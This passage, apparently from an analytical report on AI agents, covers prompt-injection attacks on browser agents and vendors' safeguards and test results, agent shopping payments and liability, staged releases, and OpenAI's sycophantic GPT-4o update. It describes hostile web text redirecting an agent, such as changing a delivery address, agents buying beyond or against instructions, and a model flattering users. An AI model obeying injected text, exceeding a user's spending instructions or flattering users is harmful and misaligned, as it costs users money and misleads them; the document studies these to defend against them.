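The restriction also applies to frames, the areas within many pages that another site fills, often with advertising. If that site isn't on the list, Chrome doesn't show the frame to the model. This blocks attacks hidden in many advertisements. It doesn't block the hostile review, because the review comes from the shop's own site and the gating function can't separate it from the shop's own text.

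An agent can also leak data just by opening a web address that contains private information. When the model composes an address, Chrome allows it only if it is known and public. This check is fixed, so an attacker can't get past it with persuasive wording.

Some hostile actions stay within an approved site. For example, the review might make the planner change the delivery address. The User Alignment Critic, a model that checks each action against the user's request without seeing the page, is meant to catch such actions. When it vetoes an action, it gives the planner feedback so the planner can try again. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user.

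Another classifier scans every page the agent sees and blocks actions that it traces to a deliberate attack. It runs while the planner is working, which saves time. The last safeguard is a confirmation before purchases and other consequential steps.

The critic can still miss attacks because it evaluates proposals from a planner that has read the hostile text. If the review only makes the planner rank the worst raincoat as the best, adding that coat to the basket matches the request, and no check will block it. The critic also has so little context that it may not be able to distinguish a wrong delivery address from a grandmother's. Anthropic's automated check in Claude in Chrome can see the latest screenshot, according to the company's safety advice to users. This gives the check more information about what a button does, but can also expose it to hostile text on the screen.

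Google tests the design with automated systems that generate malicious sites, starting from attacks that security researchers wrote. It prioritizes attacks through social media posts and advertisements, which reach many people, and attacks that could cause lasting harm, such as credential theft. Engineers see the attack success rate after each change. Google also pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach. These practices are sensible, but Parker gives no attack success rates. Google Cloud later wrote that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly", but it also didn't report how often the critic fails to do so.

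### Anthropic's results since 2025

Anthropic has published more figures on prompt injection than its competitors. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* described an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem".

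Anthropic's newer browser test appears in the September 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Fable 5.1. Professional red teamers supplied attacks for 110 environments, and Anthropic chose environments where the model was certain to encounter the attack. The attacker had ten attempts in each environment, 1,100 in total, and a program checked whether each attempt worked.

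| Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | Environments breached at least once without safeguards | Successful attempts with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |

The safeguards, which are the probes and the check on each action, clearly work against these attacks. But with zero breaches in 110 environments, the true rate could still be nearly 3% of environments at 95% confidence, assuming real attacks resemble the ones in the test. Anthropic also reused attacks it had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. Attacks developed against Fable 5.1 itself would probably succeed more often.

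According to the card, Anthropic's system may pass a conversation to an older Claude model when it touches on hacking or biology. Of Fable 5.1's 29 failures without safeguards, 20 happened after the system had switched to Opus 4.8, which it did in 11% of attempts. Attacks succeeded in roughly one in six attempts on Opus 4.8, compared with fewer than one in 100 on Fable 5.1 itself. The switched attempts may have contained stronger attacks, which would explain part of the gap. Even so, switching models to prevent one kind of misuse seems to have made another kind of attack easier, and testing Fable 5.1 without the rest of the product would have missed this.

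### OpenAI, Google and the problem of comparison

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content in OpenAI's own tests with GPT-Red, up from 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so this result partly measures how well Astra learned to resist GPT-Red in particular.

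Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, ran the second test. It used 1,810 attacks on agents that were programming, using tools or operating computers. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be only about 3%, so Gray Swan's attacks were probably harder to resist as well as more numerous.

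Google has published much less. VentureBeat compared the companies' safety documents in June 2026 and found no prompt injection results for Gemini 3.x. Google doesn't appear to have published a rate for Gemini 4 either. The security vendor PromptArmor reports successful attacks on the leading models of every provider in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, and says no other known benchmark has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. The lack of other successes could be a good sign for Gemini, but PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and tests office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio, so the result is weak evidence about auto browse.

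These percentages are a poor basis for ranking the companies because they were measured differently. Fable 5.1's result without safeguards is 2.64% when counted by attempt and 9% when counted by environment. OpenAI's 8.5% counts success within 15 attempts and covers programming as well as computer use. The companies also differ in whether they leave safeguards on, who writes the attacks, and whether they count attacks the agent never came across.

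Gray Swan runs the closest thing to a common test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts, compared with 8.5% for Astra. To show that Opus 5 is four times safer, Gray Swan would need to run both models on the same attacks with their normal safeguards. A company choosing a model for its agent should commission that test and include the sites its users visit.

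### Attackers who adapt

A test with a fixed list of attacks measures resistance to known attacks. A real attacker can buy a subscription, point the agent at his own web page and reword the hidden instructions until the agent follows them, before putting them where other people's agents will read them.

Attackers succeed much more often when they can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan results in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the figure after 100 would be 99%. Some scenarios therefore seem to have been much more resistant than others, and an attacker can look for the less resistant ones.

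An agent's resistance to hidden instructions also depends on where it operates. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a graphical screen without safeguards, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate at that point was still 57.1%. A company that tests the programming version of its agent shouldn't assume that the result also holds in the browser.

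A good score can quickly become outdated. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 with the safeguards of November 2025 did well on the test used then, but failed 16.7% of the time against newer attacks from professional red teamers. Without safeguards it failed 17.6% of the time, so the probes had become nearly useless against attacks they hadn't been trained to recognise. The old and new rates aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic also changed some test settings and counted only attacks that reached the model. Anthropic has since retired the old test because its newest models scored 0%, and OpenAI dropped two of its own tests for a similar reason.

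One partial remedy is to keep some attackers' prompts out of training and use them only for testing. OpenAI does this for jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers from a model. Half the prompts in its fixed tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. A company could do the same for prompt injection, and pay a new group of red teamers to attack the complete product before each major release. Defenders have one advantage in practice, because a person refining an attack on the live service may set off the scanner dozens of times. An account that does this is worth reviewing.

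### From a success rate to a daily count

A success rate doesn't say how many users will suffer an attack. That also depends on how often agents meet hostile text, which tests like Anthropic's can't measure because the testers make sure that every agent meets it. With assumed figures:

10,000,000 tasks a day × 1/10,000 with hostile content × 1% success = 10 successful attacks a day

That is about 3,650 a year from a system that resists 99% of attacks. The total is sensitive to both rates, and attackers can influence them:

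| Assumption | Hostile encounters a day | Successful attacks a day |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1,000 | 10 |
| Better safeguards cut success to 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| Hostile text becomes ten times as common | 10,000 | 100 |
| It becomes ten times as common and attackers find a method that works 10% of the time | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The company should plan for the last row, because criminals have a reason to spread a method once it works. The attacks would also come in bursts. An average of ten a day might mean weeks with none, then hundreds in an afternoon when someone posts a working attack on a popular site. The company therefore needs both a low average and a way to block a site for every agent within minutes.

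Successful attacks also vary in how much harm they do. Anthropic checked the successful attacks in its latest tests and judged all of them low in severity. If one success in 100 emptied a bank account, the starting figures would mean one such loss every ten days. A company can estimate its own exposure by counting what its scanners catch, then having people check a random sample of the pages the scanners let through.

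### Should these agents be on sale?

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder notes. One could conclude that companies shouldn't sell agents that read strangers' text while signed in to users' accounts. Users can't judge the risk, and the harm may be impossible to reverse, since nobody can take back emails once a criminal has them. David Robinson's complaint that OpenAI's way of releasing systems guarantees periodic failures applies especially strongly to these agents, because attackers are trying to cause those failures.

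The companies reply that they have reduced the risk enough to proceed. Anthropic says it used a pilot to improve its defences, and that the results gave it the confidence to offer Claude in Chrome on every paid plan. It still calls prompt injection "a moving target". Google calls auto browse experimental, says its safeguards don't guarantee protection, and asks users to watch important tasks. That request is hard to reconcile with Google's warning that the hostile text may be invisible. A watchful user might notice the agent opening the wrong site but could easily miss one wrong field in a long form.

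According to *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026), OpenAI has also compared prompt injection to social engineering, the tricks that fraudsters use on employees. The comparison is helpful because employers limit what each person can do alone and check large payments, rather than waiting until their staff are impossible to fool. But a fraudster has to deceive employees one at a time, while text that fools one copy of an agent may fool a million others the same day.

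Waiting for a complete solution is probably too strict, because one may never come and many tasks carry little risk. An agent that compares raincoats without being signed in anywhere can be useful now, and a successful attack on it would mostly waste time. Access to a mailbox or bank account should meet a higher standard. Before offering it, a company could reasonably be required to show low breach rates in tests of the whole product by outside attackers who adapt to its defenses, and to agree to cover losses caused by text its users could not have seen. Companies that trust their own test results should expect those losses to be affordable.

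## Handling purchases made by an agent

An agent can also waste its user's money when no criminal is involved. Suppose a user asks for blue running shoes in size 8 for up to $100 and receives grey hiking shoes that cost $140. At least four companies took part in that purchase, and three of them probably did nothing wrong.

### From the instruction to the card statement

The agent turns the sentence into a search, picks a pair and goes to the shop's checkout. The shop receives a name, an address and card details, and the order looks like any other unless the agent identifies itself. The shop's payment processor sends the card details and the total through a card network, such as Visa, to the bank that issued the card. The bank approves or declines within seconds. The cardholder later sees the shop's name, a date and $140 on the statement.

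| Company | What it usually knows | What it usually can't see | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | The instruction, the agent's steps, any confirmation | The shop's and the bank's own records | The agent misreads the request or ignores the limit |
| Shop | The order, the price, the address | The $100 limit, and often the agent | The price changes at checkout, or the page is misleading |
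| Card network | The shop, the amount, perhaps a marker for agents | The shoes and the instruction | The marker is missing or wrong |
| Bank | The customer's history, the shop, the amount | The shoes and the instruction | It approves a mistake or declines a proper purchase |

The bank's position is worse than it appears in the table. *Banks need to be at the table*, an opinion article in American Banker, explains that fraud checks rely on signs of a human customer, such as a familiar device and typing rhythm. An agent in a data centre has neither, and its traffic can look like a bot attack, so the bank may decline purchases that its customers wanted.

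Comparing all the records may not settle a dispute either. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders it anyway. The AI company has the instruction, the shop has the order and the payment service has the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing links the charge to the task. The agent may have used access that the user granted weeks earlier, which still worked at the checkout because the instruction not to buy never left the AI company's systems.

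### How a signed authorisation works

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, tries to link a purchase to the user's approval with digital signatures. The user's device holds a secret key and combines it with the text of a record to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed that exact text. If somebody later changes $100 to $140 in the record, the check fails.

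PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal. The first version had three signed records, called mandates, for the user's intent, the basket and the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two linked ones, a Checkout Mandate for what the user is buying and a Payment Mandate for paying for it. When the user is present, a purchase works roughly like this:

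1. The shop prepares a checkout with the item and the total.
2. The user reviews it and signs both mandates.
3. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the company that holds the user's card details. That company verifies it and releases a payment credential.
4. The agent gives the credential and the Checkout Mandate to the shop, which checks that the mandate matches its own checkout and then takes the payment.
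5. Receipts for the checkout and the payment complete the record, and either side can produce them in a dispute.

A user who will be away when the agent makes a purchase can't sign the finished checkout. Instead, the user signs "open" mandates in advance, with constraints such as which shops and items are acceptable, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, a payment vendor's guide.

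If the user has signed a $100 limit, the company holding the card details should refuse a $140 payment. Preventing the agent from buying the wrong shoes is harder, because a constraint of "shoes" would allow the hiking pair at $95. An AI model also has to translate the user's sentence into constraints. If it writes a limit of $140 and the user signs without reading, the signature becomes evidence against the user. The Fortune article recommends showing people the structured version before the agent starts, which is sensible but gives them one more thing to approve. AP2 also doesn't protect the user when an agent clicks through an ordinary website with a saved card.

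### OpenAI's checkout protocol

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 for Instant Checkout, which lets people buy things inside ChatGPT. FStech's *Banks, bots and buying* reports that it began with Etsy sellers in the United States and Shopify merchants, then expanded through deals with Walmart and PayPal. As first published, the protocol solves a somewhat different problem from AP2.

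| | Google's AP2 | OpenAI's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Prove what the user authorised | Let shops sell inside a chat |
| Checkout | Left to a separate commerce protocol | The shop's system runs it and ChatGPT displays it |
| Spending limit | Part of what the user signs | A payment token for one shop, a maximum amount and a limited time |
| Evidence of the instruction | A signed record that several companies can check | Mainly OpenAI's own logs |
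| Returns | Outside the protocol | The shop handles them as the seller |

OpenAI's token protects well against theft, because a criminal who copied it could not spend it at another shop. It helps less with the shoes, because if the user approves a $140 checkout, the token allows $140, and only OpenAI's logs show that the original limit was $100. AP2's designers describe it as a security feature that operates within a commerce protocol, so the two protocols aren't strictly rivals.

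### Evidence without a refund rule

Critics of signed records object that the records show what happened but don't settle who must refund the buyer. AP2's *Core concepts* page more or less concedes this, saying the protocol supplies evidence that "helps payment networks establish clear and fair principles" for accountability, which leaves the networks to set those principles. Mike Lozanoff, who runs merchant services at JPMorgan Chase, told Payments Dive that the rules "are not fully formed yet" and that it isn't clear who has to fix the problem when an agent buys something its user never requested.

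The objection is correct, but assigning liability often requires evidence first. In 2015 the main American card networks made the card issuer or the shop, whichever had not adopted chip technology, pay for counterfeit fraud in shops. They could do this because the payment data showed whether a chip was used. A network could similarly charge the loss to a shop that ignored a signed limit, or to an AI company whose agent exceeded one.

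Congress may require better records before anyone writes such a rule. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. According to the Fortune article, the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the AI company, the shop and the payment service.

### Disputing the $140 shoes

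The buyer's easiest option is to return the shoes. In the European Union, consumers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage. The United States has no general federal right to return things bought online, so returns there depend on the shop's policy. A shop that refuses can reasonably argue that it delivered exactly what the agent ordered, and that nearly every American state has a law under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it.

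Under American credit card rules, the buyer could claim that the purchase was unauthorised, which would limit their liability to $50. But a purchase counts as unauthorised only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. The buyer gave the agent a card and told it to buy shoes, so the bank will argue that the agent had authority and used it badly. The buyer of the shirt in Fortune's example has a stronger claim, because they had forbidden any purchase.

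The buyer could also claim a billing error, which covers goods that the buyer didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The shop will reply that it delivered as agreed with the agent. Wearing the shoes could weaken the claim by suggesting that the buyer accepted them. The buyer must write to the bank within 60 days of the statement, and can withhold the disputed amount while the bank investigates.

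Debit cards are worse for the buyer because the money has already left the account and federal debit rules contain no similar claim for goods the buyer refuses. The rules limit the customer's liability for unauthorised transfers, except when the customer gave the card or its details to a person who then exceeded the customer's authority. The customer bears those losses until they tell the bank to stop accepting payments from that person. Evotek's *When AI Shopping Bots Go Rogue*, a company blog post, notes that it is unclear whether an AI agent is a "person" here. The buyer may lose either way. If the agent is a person, or acts for the AI company (which is legally a person), the exception applies. If it is only a tool, the bank can say that the customer made the payment. No court appears to have settled this, and a purchase caused by a criminal's hidden instructions would raise another question.

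The card networks voluntarily promise customers more protection than federal law requires, including no liability for unauthorised transactions, but this still depends on what "unauthorised" means. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reports that banks hold customers responsible for purchases made by an agent they authorised. It names American Express as the only credit card provider that covers incorrect purchases by AI. The article's main expert runs an identity-checking company that would benefit from stricter checks on agents, but his description fits the rules.

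The remaining option is a claim against the AI company, though some terms, such as Google's, make users responsible for unexpected purchases. A buyer could still argue that the company broke a promise, and the argument is much stronger if the $100 was a "spending limit" in the product's settings than if it was a sentence in a chat. Few people will sue over $40, so the practical order is to return the shoes, ask the AI company to cover the postage, and dispute the charge if the shop refuses the return.

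### Who wants whom to pay

In September 2026, a coalition of global banks publicly warned that shopping agents could expose card details, weaken payment security and outpace consumer protections (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports another of their worries, that consumers are unsure whether the agents are on their side. Banks have an interest in raising these concerns because they handle the disputes and may end up paying for them. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that major banks are also moving to keep agents out of customer accounts.

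The law firm Freshfields (2026) compares the problem with a British scheme for fraud victims, in which the sending and receiving payment firms equally split reimbursement of up to £85,000. A similar rule for agents could be expensive, so Freshfields suggests that payment companies agree with agent developers on how to share losses.

At a November 2026 conference held by The Clearing House, a payment company owned by large banks, a New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) adds that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. This is the best argument for the attorney's view, because only the AI company has the instruction and can improve the agent. The cost also looks bearable. If one purchase in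 1,000 exceeded its instructions and each cost $30 to put right, the company would pay an average of 3 cents per purchase.

AI companies can fairly reply that whether an agent "exceeds its instructions" is easy to judge when the user sets a price limit, but hard when the user asks for "something nice for my sister". A good rule would therefore start with limits that software can check, such as price, shop and quantity, and leave matters of taste to the return policy.

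Shops mainly want to know when an agent is buying and to avoid paying for its mistakes. How to recognise these purchases and assign responsibility for them was a major topic at a March meeting of the U.S. Payments Forum, which includes banks, card networks and merchants (Digital Transactions, 2026). The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that all four global card networks have launched frameworks for agents, so merchants have to choose between them before a standard emerges. The acting head of New York's financial regulator said in June that the agency wants to maintain long-standing consumer protections as AI spreads (Pizzolato, 2026, *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*).

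### Can a shop refuse agents?

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose assistant signs in to customers' Amazon accounts and orders for them. Amazon said the assistant's activity was disguised as ordinary browsing, broke the store's terms and continued after several demands to stop. It argues that shopping agents should operate openly and respect a store's decision to refuse them, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Perplexity answered that people may use their own assistant to shop and that Amazon cares more about showing them ads (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Each company's argument serves its own interests but has some merit.

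In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop its agent, Comet, from accessing Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if the customer had agreed. The order never took effect, because higher courts suspended it during the appeal, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled it on 4 August. *Who’s Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) explains that the federal hacking law concerns access by a person, and that the court called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes". The court reasoned that the customer had accessed Amazon, partly because Comet sent its instructions through the customer's own device. On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Comet, according to MediaPost's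 *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling concerned a preliminary order under computer-access laws and does not give agents a right to shop. Shops can still enforce their terms, sue under other legal theories and block agents technically, and Amazon has done all three. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The case is back in the district court. Amazon had also just blocked Meta's Muse assistant, after Meta declined to remove the store from it. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' passwords, while Meta says Muse can use the passwords without seeing them.

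The ruling may be less helpful to agents that run on the AI company's own computers, such as OpenAI's dots, because they don't reach the shop through the customer's device. The "tool" argument also has a drawback for users, because when a company wins access by arguing that the customer did the shopping, it becomes easier for a bank to argue that the customer should pay.

### Controls for the product team

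A spending limit should cover the full total, including tax and delivery, and the payment system should enforce it so that it holds even if the model fails to apply it. A single-use card number with a $100 maximum would have stopped the $140 purchase even at a shop that doesn't support AP2. It would also address another concern from the Clearing House panel, that a shopping task could give software access to more of a bank account than the purchase requires. The product also needs a daily limit, because an agent allowed $100 per task could spend $2,000 in a day across 20 tasks.

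Merchant lists can start with shops that accept agents and offer free returns. At other shops, the agent can compare prices but leave the purchase to the user. When a shop refuses agents, the agent should tell the user and stop. Trying to get around the block could put the user's account at risk and give the shop evidence for a lawsuit.

A delay before payment lets the user catch a mistake before it costs anything. The agent might prepare the order, send a photo with the total, and wait 30 minutes before paying. Delaying payment is better than paying and cancelling later, since the shop may already have packed the order. Users will want to skip the wait for groceries or the last two concert tickets, but it makes sense to require it for a first purchase from an unfamiliar shop.

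The receipt should show the original instruction above what the agent bought, such as "blue running shoes, up to $100" above "grey hiking shoes, $140". It should also give the return deadline and a reference number that the shop and the bank can match to their own records. Shops are also preparing their own evidence. Sheridan and colleagues advise them to keep old versions of their pages and prices, so that they can distinguish what a page displayed from how an agent interpreted it.

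Finally, the receipt needs a button for reporting a wrong purchase, and the reports should go to a person with the authority to pay refunds. If the log shows that the agent broke a limit, the company should start the return and cover whatever the shop doesn't refund. If the user approved the purchase after seeing a clear picture and price, helping with the return is probably enough. The company should decide within a week or so, because a buyer who waits two months for an answer may lose the right to dispute the charge with the bank.

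## Testing a feature, releasing it in stages and withdrawing it

A button for reporting wrong purchases helps only after somebody has received the wrong shoes. Before that, the company can look for such mistakes while they are still few and cheap. For a shopping agent, the work might go in this order:

1. Risk assessment: the team lists what could go wrong and who would suffer, including the harms that the law tells it to consider.
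2. Tests of the whole product: testers use the real app, since a model that behaves well alone may behave differently with a saved card and a hostile web page.
3. Written release criteria: the safety and product heads agree which results would justify a release, preferably before anyone has seen the results.
4. Internal use: employees shop with the agent. They catch a lot, but they know what it can't do and tend not to ask for it.
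5. A small public group: perhaps 1% of users, or volunteers.
6. Wider release: the company enlarges the group step by step and checks the results before each enlargement.
7. Switching off: staff rehearse withdrawing the feature. They may never need this step, but it has to work before the first outsider uses the agent.

Releasing a feature in stages limits how many people each failure reaches, but it doesn't prevent the periodic failures that David Robinson complained about when he left OpenAI.

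### Criteria that can stop a release

Teams should set the release criteria before they see the test results, because teams close to a deadline find reasons to accept disappointing ones. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) proposes a signed record for each release that combines the test results, unresolved findings, a threshold for each kind of risk, access limits, monitoring, the rollback plan, the approval and an expiry date. The proposal doesn't describe any company's practice, but the expiry date is a good idea that teams could adopt now. The model and the shops covered by an approval in March may both have changed by September.

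For the shopping agent, part of the record might look like this, with invented numbers:

| What the team checks | Before 1% of users get the agent | Before everyone gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders above the user's limit | None in 3,000 test orders | None in 30,000 real orders |
| Wrong item, as judged by reviewers | At most 30 in 3,000 test orders | At most 20 in a random 2,000 real orders |
| Hidden instructions on web pages | Outside attackers fail to trigger a payment | New attackers fail too |
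| Switching off | Works within 15 minutes in a drill | Works within 15 minutes with real tasks running |
| Objections from testers | The person who can block the launch has answered each in writing | The same, including objections from users |

The objections need their own row because testers often notice something before anybody has a number for it.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the agent completes 3,000 test orders without once exceeding the user's limit. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, a run this clean would be unlikely:

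0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A higher failure rate would make it less likely still. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean tests. For a product that handles two million tasks a day, this gives:

| Clean tests | Failure rate is below about | Failures a day that this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 | 60,000 |
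| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 |

The daily figures are upper limits, and the true number may be zero. But a team that reports "no failures in 3,000 tests" hasn't ruled out 2,000 failures on the first day. If one test fails, the limit rises, and the team would need about 4,750 tests in total to bring it back down. If engineers fix the fault by changing the agent, then strictly speaking the count should start again, because the earlier tests were of a different agent.

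Three million tests are expensive mainly because somebody has to check the results. At one minute per result, checking them all would take 50,000 hours of people's time. Software can check whether an order exceeded $100, but it is less reliable at judging whether the shoes were blue.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the team ran its 3,000 orders as 100 orders at each of 30 shops, and failures depend mostly on how a shop's checkout works, it has in effect tested only 30 shops. Thirty clean results only put the share of shops with problems below about 10%. Making tests resemble real use is harder. Testers write tidy requests in one language, while customers change their minds halfway through, share accounts and shop during sales. Eslamimehr gives a similar warning about his own experiment, which sent 84 cases to each of ten models. The models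 rarely complied with harmful requests, but each had one attempt per case, with no tools and no earlier conversation, so he doesn't treat the result as an upper limit for real use. A random sample of orders also doesn't represent what a determined attacker would try.

A small public release supplies some of the missing tests. If 1% of users get the agent, it handles 20,000 real tasks a day and reaches three million in 150 days. At 10% of users, it would take 15 days. But a failure counts only if someone notices it. If users report one failure in ten, the company needs ten times as many tasks without a report, or 30 million, to support the same claim. Automatic checks on the total price and reviews of random samples can catch many of the failures that users don't report. A low spending limit also makes sense during this stage, because the company can cap the size of a loss long before it can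 prove that losses are rare.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, some of whom asked it for advice about their health or marriages.

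OpenAI updates a model partly by having it answer prompts, scoring the answers with several reward signals, and training it towards the answers that score well. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

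OpenAI then tested the update. Offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared questions about subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on malicious users and also covered questions about suicide and health, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying emotional reliance, but this work wasn't yet part of the release process. In an A/B test, which compared the new version with the old one, the small number of users who received the update seemed to like it.

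OpenAI's expert testers are employees who talk to each new model at length before release, in what the company calls "vibe checks". They were less comfortable with the update, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while, and some worried more about a change in tone and style. Despite the testers' doubts, OpenAI released the update because it had good numbers and users had liked it. The company later called this "the wrong call".

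OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

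The A/B test was a small public stage, so OpenAI did release in stages. But the test relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings, and thumbs-up ratings were also part of what had pushed the model towards flattery. A model trained to please users will do well when the company asks whether users are pleased. Eslamimehr's formula for safeguards with a shared weakness describes the problem. If γ is the chance that something disables every check at once, and the checks otherwise fail independently, the chance that all of them miss a problem is at most

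γ + (1 − γ) × (the product of their separate miss rates)

Four checks that each miss one problem in ten would together miss only one in 10,000 if they failed independently. But if 5% of problems escape all four for a shared reason, the combined miss rate is at least 5%, and a fifth check with the same weakness won't catch those problems. OpenAI's expert testers were valuable because they didn't rely on the ratings.

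OpenAI's bigger mistake seems to have been moving the update to all users in about a day, with the testers' doubt unresolved. "Slightly off" is a vague complaint, and a company that stopped for every such remark would release very little. But OpenAI could have kept the update at a small share of users for another week, asked the uneasy testers for examples and turned those into a test.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised better training, more testing by users before release and a choice of personalities. Willison (2025), a software developer who had called that explanation "relatively thin", compared the longer one of 2 May to a good review of a service outage. In it OpenAI promised to:

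- treat personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (confidently stating false things) as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good;
- add sycophancy tests to the release process;
- give more weight to expert testers;
- sometimes let volunteers try an "alpha" version first;
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

Later releases show part of this change. The safety document for GPT-5, from August 2025, included a sycophancy score, and the new model did better on it than GPT-4o. The shelved launch of Astra in autumn 2026 also shows that bad test results can stop a release. The harder promise was to stop a release when the numbers are good but the testers are uneasy. OpenAI doesn't appear to have publicly described doing so, and Robinson's account of a company sprinting between launches gives some reason to doubt the promise.

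### How Google widened auto browse

Google gave its Chrome agent to the public much more slowly. Tabriz, in *The new era of browsing*, lists what testers had already used auto browse for, including collecting tax documents and renewing driving licences. It then became available to larger groups during 2026:

| Date | Who gained access |
|---|---|
| 28 January | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States, on desktop computers, as a preview |
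| 18 August | The same American subscribers, on Android phones |
| October | Desktop users in India |
| 3 December | Subscribers to the cheaper AI Plus plan, in the United States and India |

Android Authority's *Chrome's latest feature lets you put your web browsing on autopilot* (2026) gives the January date, and Dsilva (2026) gives the August date in *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android*. Cubbins (2026) reports the Indian release in *Google expands Gemini in Chrome to Android in India*. McNeal dates the Android release to May, but Google only announced it then. In *Bringing the best of Gemini in Chrome to Android*, Google said the release would start at the end of June on selected phones. Google may have started on time with a few phones, or it may have been late.

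Each step changed mainly one thing (the device, the country or the price of the plan), which makes problems easier to trace. If wrong purchases had doubled in late August, Google could have looked first at phones, where confirmations are smaller and people read them while walking. If it had added phones, India and the cheaper plan on the same day, it would have had to separate three possible causes.

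Google hasn't published the results it required before each expansion, so the steps don't show how strict the checks between them were. Ordinary business reasons could also explain the sequence. Agents are expensive to run, so a company might start with its best-paying customers even if it had no safety concerns. AI Plus is on sale in more than 160 countries and territories, as McNeal notes, and the December expansion covers two of them. Early results may also look better than later ones, because someone who buys an expensive AI plan in January probably knows more about agents than someone who finds a new button in December.

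### Utah's pilot for acne prescriptions

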